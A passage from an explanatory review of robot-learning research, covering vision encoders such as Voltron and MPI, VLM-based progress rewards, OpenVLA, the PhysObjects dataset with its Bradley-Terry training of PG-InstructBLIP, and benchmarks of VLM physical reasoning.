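The fifth test is the closest to the lab's work on rewards. Because Gen can generate captions, it can also calculate how probable a caption is for a given pair of frames. Karamcheti and colleagues took videos of a person and a robot turning on a tap and calculated the probability of "opening the faucet" at each moment. The score rose as the hand or gripper reached the handle and again when the water began to run. Scores from R3M and from CLIP, a general model trained to match images with text, varied almost at random. R3M's result is surprising because the model was explicitly trained to increase its language score over the course of a clip.

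A score like this could serve as a reward for partial progress. The Lego arm needed hand-written terms for this, whereas here a short phrase is enough. But the evidence consists of plots for three activities, with no measure of accuracy, and nobody trained a policy on the scores. Also, once the tap was on, the score stayed high for the person but, for unexplained reasons, tapered off for the robot. An agent trained on such a reward could lose reward by finishing the task and leaving the tap running.

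*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (ICLR 2025), which Sadigh co-authored, pursued the same idea with a general-purpose VLM. Given a task description and frames from a video, the VLM estimates how complete the task is in each frame. The frames are shuffled because a VLM that sees them in order tends to produce steadily rising numbers whatever the images show. This approach needs no training on captioned clips. RoboReward later showed that a fine-tuned VLM's progress scores can train a policy.

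### Later comparisons

Several other groups have since reported that their own vision models outperform Voltron. In *Learning Manipulation by Predicting Interaction*, Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2024) trained a model called MPI on frames from the start, middle and end of an action. Given two of these frames and a description, MPI predicts the missing frame and locates the object involved. They report better results than MVP, R3M and Voltron, although MPI uses Voltron's method of combining patches and the same frozen language model. *Modeling Fine-Grained Hand-Object Dynamics for Egocentric Video Representation Learning* (2025) reports outperforming both MVP and Voltron by more than 10 percent in the simulated kitchen.

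*Predictive Representation Learning for Manipulation via Streaming Egocentric 3D Hand Forecasting* (2025) describes a model that learns by predicting hand movements. It reached 79.9 percent in the kitchen, one point above MPI, using a network the same size as those of MPI, MVP and Voltron. All three older models clearly beat CLIP and a standard image classifier. Each of these comparisons comes from a team promoting a new model, but the teams all found that Voltron is better than general-purpose image features and that predicting motion or interaction can improve on it.

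That advantage may not hold when the scene changes. Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, trained policies on 15 frozen vision models, then changed the lighting and textures or added stray objects. R3M did well in the original scenes, but in the altered ones the best model designed for robots ranked seventh. A small network trained on ordinary photographs with a method called DINO beat every model designed for robots. Burns and colleagues did not test Voltron, and Voltron's own robustness test covered two tasks, so it is unclear whether captions would have helped.

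Robot recordings may be better training data than human videos. *Robots Pre-Train Robots* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) retrained R3M on recordings of a robot arm instead of people, and policies built on the retrained model performed better. Voltron was trained on human videos because robot recordings were scarce, but that reason weakens as robot datasets grow.

A pretrained encoder also doesn't help with every kind of learning. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers agents that learn to predict the results of their actions and use those predictions to improve their policies. Agents that learned their own visual representations from scratch usually did at least as well as those with a pretrained encoder such as R3M.

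### From separate encoders to whole policies

Karamcheti, Nair, Kollar, Liang and Sadigh went on to work on Prismatic, a family of general-purpose VLMs, and OpenVLA, a robot policy built from one of them (both 2024). As Song, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models*, OpenVLA's developers fine-tuned the VLM on 970,000 robot demonstrations so that it outputs robot actions in response to camera images and an instruction. Voltron needs a small policy on top of its frozen encoder for each new task, whereas OpenVLA trains vision, language and action together across many tasks. However, OpenVLA has to round each movement to one of a fixed set of values, which limits its precision.

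OpenVLA still starts from pretrained vision. It combines an encoder trained on images paired with text (SigLIP) with one trained on images alone (DINOv2). Voltron used a single encoder to capture both meaning and spatial detail, but each version gave up some of one for more of the other. Using two encoders avoids this tradeoff but makes the model larger.

Voltron's general approach of training vision first and the policy afterwards is still in use in 2026, although instruction-following policies such as OpenVLA now usually get their encoder as part of a general VLM. In *CLAMP*, Liu, Choromanski and colleagues (2026) call pretrained image representations a standard approach for policies that copy demonstrations. But they argue that these representations miss the three-dimensional information that precise manipulation needs, and propose pretraining on 3D data instead.

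## Teaching a vision-language model what objects are like

Voltron's arm learned each task from demonstrations. A robot can also follow a plan that an LLM generates from a written instruction, but the LLM needs a description of the scene. An object detector can label an object "cup", but the label doesn't show whether the cup is fragile or full, so Gao and colleagues had the planner query a VLM for these properties.

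InstructBLIP, the best open-source VLM at the time of the experiments, identified what was in a container only 35 percent of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 39.5 percent. The researchers attributed this to training data with few examples of physical reasoning about objects, so they collected a dataset of such examples.

### The PhysObjects dataset

PhysObjects adds labels to frames from first-person video filmed in ordinary homes. It covers eight main concepts. Five apply to every object: mass, fragility and deformability, which are matters of degree, and material and transparency, which have categories such as "glass" or "opaque". The other three apply only to containers: what is inside, whether the container can easily carry liquid, and whether it is sealed. The researchers kept density and liquid capacity out of training to test whether the model could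 handle concepts it had not been taught. They omitted friction because it is hard to judge without touching the object.

Annotators chose a label for concepts with categories. For concepts that vary by degree, they gave preference pairs by marking which of two objects had more of the quality, or marking the pair as equal or unclear. Judging that a sponge is more deformable than a mug is easier than rating the sponge's deformability on a scale of ten.

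573 crowd-workers supplied 39,600 annotations, three for each example. At least two of the three agreed on 94 percent of examples, but all three agreed on only 58 percent. Another 417,000 annotations came from rules about object categories, such as that any television is heavier than any pen. These make up most of the dataset but made little difference to accuracy on the crowd-sourced test examples, which was 87.4 percent for a model trained without them and 87.5 percent with them.

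### From yes and no to a comparison

A preference pair compares two objects, but InstructBLIP looks at one image at a time and answers in words. To train it on comparisons, Gao and colleagues needed a number for each object. They asked a question such as "Is this object fragile?" and divided the probability the model gave to "yes" by the probability it gave to "no":

s = p(yes) / p(no)

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a person would judge object 1 to have more of the quality than object 2:

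P = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

In a made-up example, the model gives a drinking glass a probability of 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", and a door key 0.1 and 0.9. The glass scores 4 and the key 0.11. The predicted probability that a person would call the glass more fragile is 4 / (4 + 0.11), or 97 percent.

Training then compares this prediction with the annotator's answer, using the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[y₁ log P + y₂ log(1 − P)]

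Here y₁ is 1 and y₂ is 0 if the annotator chose object 1, these values are swapped if they chose object 2, and both are 0.5 if they marked the pair as equal. The loss is about 0.03 if the annotator chose the glass and about 3.6 if they chose the key, in which case training would push the key's score up and the glass's down. For an equal pair, the loss is lowest when the two scores match.

The lab's 2017 preference method rests on the same idea. The Bradley-Terry probability can also be written as

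P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(log s₁ − log s₂)))

which is the 2017 formula with log s in place of the weighted sum of features. Here, a neural network computes the score directly from an image, and the answers come from many people, so the model learns a shared judgement instead of an individual taste.

The formula depends only on the ratio between the two scores, so multiplying every score by ten would leave every prediction unchanged. The comparisons can therefore teach the model to rank objects by weight, but they don't determine the point at which an object counts as heavy.

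For concepts with categories, training raises the probability of the annotators' label. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned InstructBLIP on all eight concepts together and named the result PG-InstructBLIP, for "physically grounded".

### How the planner uses the answers

An object detector first lists the objects in the scene. GPT-4 receives this list, the task and a library of five actions: go to an object, pick it up, put it down, bring it to the person, and stop. It can then send the VLM any question about any object. For each object, the VLM returns its three most likely answers with their probabilities. GPT-4 continues querying the VLM until it has enough information, then writes a numbered plan or reports that the task is impossible.

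GPT-4's prompt includes a worked example in which a person asks for the heaviest of a bottle, a bowl, a countertop, a shirt and a lock. Asked "Is this object heavy?", the VLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 for the countertop, 0.35 for the lock and 0.24 for the bottle. The example plan skips the countertop, which the robot can't carry, and fetches the lock. The ranking comes from the VLM's answers, but the decision about what the robot can lift is based on the object's name. The name would not be enough for a suitcase, which might be empty or full of books.

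Names can also be wrong. In one test scene, where one task was to fetch the heaviest object, the detector labelled a dumbbell as a hair dryer. A planner using only names would have had little reason to choose the dumbbell.

### Results and what they measure

The table shows percent accuracy on the crowd-sourced test examples. The text-only LLM received each object's correct name and 128 labelled examples per concept, but no images.

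| Concept | Text-only LLM | InstructBLIP | PG-InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 73.3 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Fragility | 64.9 | 78.4 | 94.6 |
| Deformability | 62.8 | 67.4 | 93.0 |
| Material | 73.9 | 67.1 | 84.6 |
| Transparency | 82.2 | 85.8 | 90.1 |
| Contents | 50.9 | 35.1 | 83.3 |
| Can contain liquid | 92.2 | 59.4 | 87.5 |
| Is sealed | 80.6 | 74.2 | 87.1 |
| Average | 72.6 | 66.2 | 87.5 |

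Fine-tuning raised the VLM's average by 21 points, but not all of that gain comes from better use of the images. The text-only LLM also beat the untuned VLM on average, so object names and some labelled examples are enough to answer many of the questions. The 15-point gap between the text-only LLM and the fine-tuned VLM better measures what vision adds, although the VLM also learned from far more examples. The gap is widest for questions about a container's contents, which can't be inferred from its name. The text-only LLM did better at judging whether a container can carry liquid, but that test has only 64 examples and the difference is three objects.

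Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the two held-out concepts from 59.8 to 71.7 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the untuned model did only somewhat better than chance. Some of what the model learned evidently carried over to these concepts, perhaps because density is related to mass and material. But fine-tuning also lowered scores by about four points on two general tests of visual question answering.

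Gao and colleagues then tested plans for 51 tasks in eight photographed scenes. A person outside the research team judged whether each plan would accomplish the task.

| Type of task | No VLM | InstructBLIP | PG-InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept | 36.8% | 68.4% | 84.1% |
| Several concepts | 27.8% | 27.8% | 94.4% |
| Common knowledge | 35.7% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| All tasks | 33.3% | 56.9% | 88.2% |

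The untuned VLM gave no benefit on tasks that combine concepts, such as finding a metal container that can hold water. These tasks need several correct answers in a row, so a VLM that is often wrong will usually make the plan fail. Fine-tuning helped much less with common knowledge, such as recognising a container from its label, where the gain was a single task.

On a real robot arm, plans made with PG-InstructBLIP succeeded on nine of ten tasks, compared with four of ten for InstructBLIP. One task was to put the two lightest objects into the least deformable container. The researchers made sure that the robot carried out every action successfully, so this was another test of planning, and the arm did not have to work out how firmly to hold a fragile object. The test was also small, with only ten tasks in two scenes.

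The wording of questions affected this model's answers too, as it does for models that judge behaviour. Paraphrasing the training questions lowered the fine-tuned model's average accuracy only slightly, to 84.1 percent, but a bigger change could still cause errors. The model was trained on the question "Is this object transparent, translucent, or opaque?" Given a question from GPT-4 about whether a glass jar was translucent, it wrongly assigned "yes" a probability of 0.91.

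### From "heavier" to kilograms

To decide whether it can lift a box, a robot needs an estimate of the box's weight, which a ranking doesn't provide. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training on real measurements. In *PhysQuantAgent*, Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) instead asked general-purpose VLMs, without fine-tuning, to estimate mass in kilograms. They filmed about 300 everyday objects from all sides and weighed most of them on a digital scale. Half weighed less than about 80 grams.

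Their accuracy measure divides the smaller of the true and estimated masses by the larger, so a perfect estimate scores 1. For a 100-gram object, guesses of 80 and 125 grams both score 0.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.721 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.778. Adding visual aids to the images, such as a box around the object or its measured width and height, raised the best scores to 0.754 and 0.806. The measurements can mislead the model, because the laser that measures distance passes through glass and makes transparent objects seem larger.

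Yokomizo and colleagues used the estimates to set a robot's grip force before it touched an object. In their demonstration, the robot lifted an object it had failed to lift using an older method's estimate. They give no success rate over many objects, and an average of 0.8 could include estimates that are far too low.

Other robot systems now use physical quantities similarly. *CoRAL* (2026) describes a planner that gets estimates of an object's mass and friction coefficient from GPT-4o and uses them in an internal model of the scene. *PhysVGGT* (2026) presents a specialised vision model that estimates an object's mass and the friction at each point of an image, then derives how hard to squeeze at each point. Both sets of estimates are still guesses from appearance. *ViTacPhys* (2026) adds touch, using recordings of people handling 60 objects, and reports 97.5 percent accuracy for friction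 on new objects from familiar categories.

### How well newer models understand physics

Gao and colleagues' comparison used a VLM from 2023, so newer models might need less specialised training. *PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 VLMs on 10,002 multiple-choice questions about images and videos. GPT-4o did best, with 49.5 percent, while people scored 95.9 percent. On questions about object properties such as mass and elasticity, where guessing would give 25 percent, GPT-4o scored 56.9 percent. The version of InstructBLIP that Gao and colleagues started from scored 41.1 percent on the subset of these questions it could take.

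Larger models and more of the usual training data brought little improvement on PhysBench. Gao and colleagues similarly found that a smaller InstructBLIP started seven points behind the larger one but matched it after fine-tuning. Both findings suggest that the models needed suitable examples more than they needed to be larger.

Chow and colleagues also fine-tuned a VLM on PhysBench data and used it to guide a simulated robot arm. In a task involving force, success rose from 20 to 60 percent as reasoning errors fell from 50 to 10 percent. Errors in carrying out the movement, which Gao and colleagues excluded from their robot test, stayed at 30 percent.

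More recent models do better in some respects. In *PhysVista*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 VLMs on videos of physical events. They argue that models can answer some PhysBench questions from the text alone, and they removed such questions from their own test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on reasoning about the events, with 67.9 percent, ahead of GPT-6 Sol with 62.7 percent.

Progress was less clear on two skills that a robot planner would need. When asked for the ratio between two objects' sizes, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol were both right 35 percent of the time, while the older GPT-5.2 had the best score, 43 percent. GPT-5.2 also did better at recognising when a video doesn't show enough to answer a question, such as one about friction. It scored 76 percent, compared with 60 for GPT-6 Sol and 57 for Claude Opus 5.5. A planner that queries a VLM about the contents of a closed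 box needs one that can answer "unknown". Peng and colleagues tested events in videos rather than household objects in photographs, so their scores can't be compared directly with those on PhysObjects.

### Deciding what to do with an object

A robot can know what an object is like and still not know what it should do with it. Gao and colleagues leave this kind of social reasoning, such as judging what is acceptable to move when cleaning a table, to future work. *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023), also from Sadigh's lab, takes up almost exactly this problem. Its example is a robot tidying a desk with an elaborate Lego sports car on it. Most people would leave the car intact, but the robot may not be able to tell from across the desk whether it is a display model or a toy.

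The system starts with a list of the objects. For each one, GPT-4 writes a question that would help decide how to tidy it and chooses an angle for a close-up photo. The robot takes the photo, and a VLM uses it to answer the question. After up to five rounds, GPT-4 picks one of five ways to tidy the object. For a cup, the options include putting it on a coaster if it holds a drink and throwing it away if it is cracked.

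The researchers tested this on photographs of 308 objects on 70 cluttered surfaces, taking the majority choice of five annotators as the correct answer. They report an average improvement of 12.9 points across very different comparisons. The system beat a version that asked no questions by 27.7 points, but its 6-point lead over a version that asked questions without close-ups was not statistically significant. The evidence for asking questions is therefore much stronger than the evidence for moving the camera for close-ups.

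The VLM was probably part of the problem. People could answer 35.5 percent more of the questions from the close-ups GPT-4 chose than from the photo of the whole scene, but InstructBLIP's accuracy rose only from 52 to 56 percent, and a photo from the front helped it just as much. On a real robot arm with 11 objects, the full system did about 15 points better than the simpler versions, although the robot was given each object's location and used hand-written skills.

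Even a perfect VLM would not always lead to the right action, because the annotators agreed only 67 percent of the time. People differ, for instance, about when something counts as dirty. The researchers took eight questions to which the system and a person had given the same wrong answer, and added information about the individual's preferences. Accuracy improved by 86 percent on average. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that for some objects the robot has to know what their owner wants.
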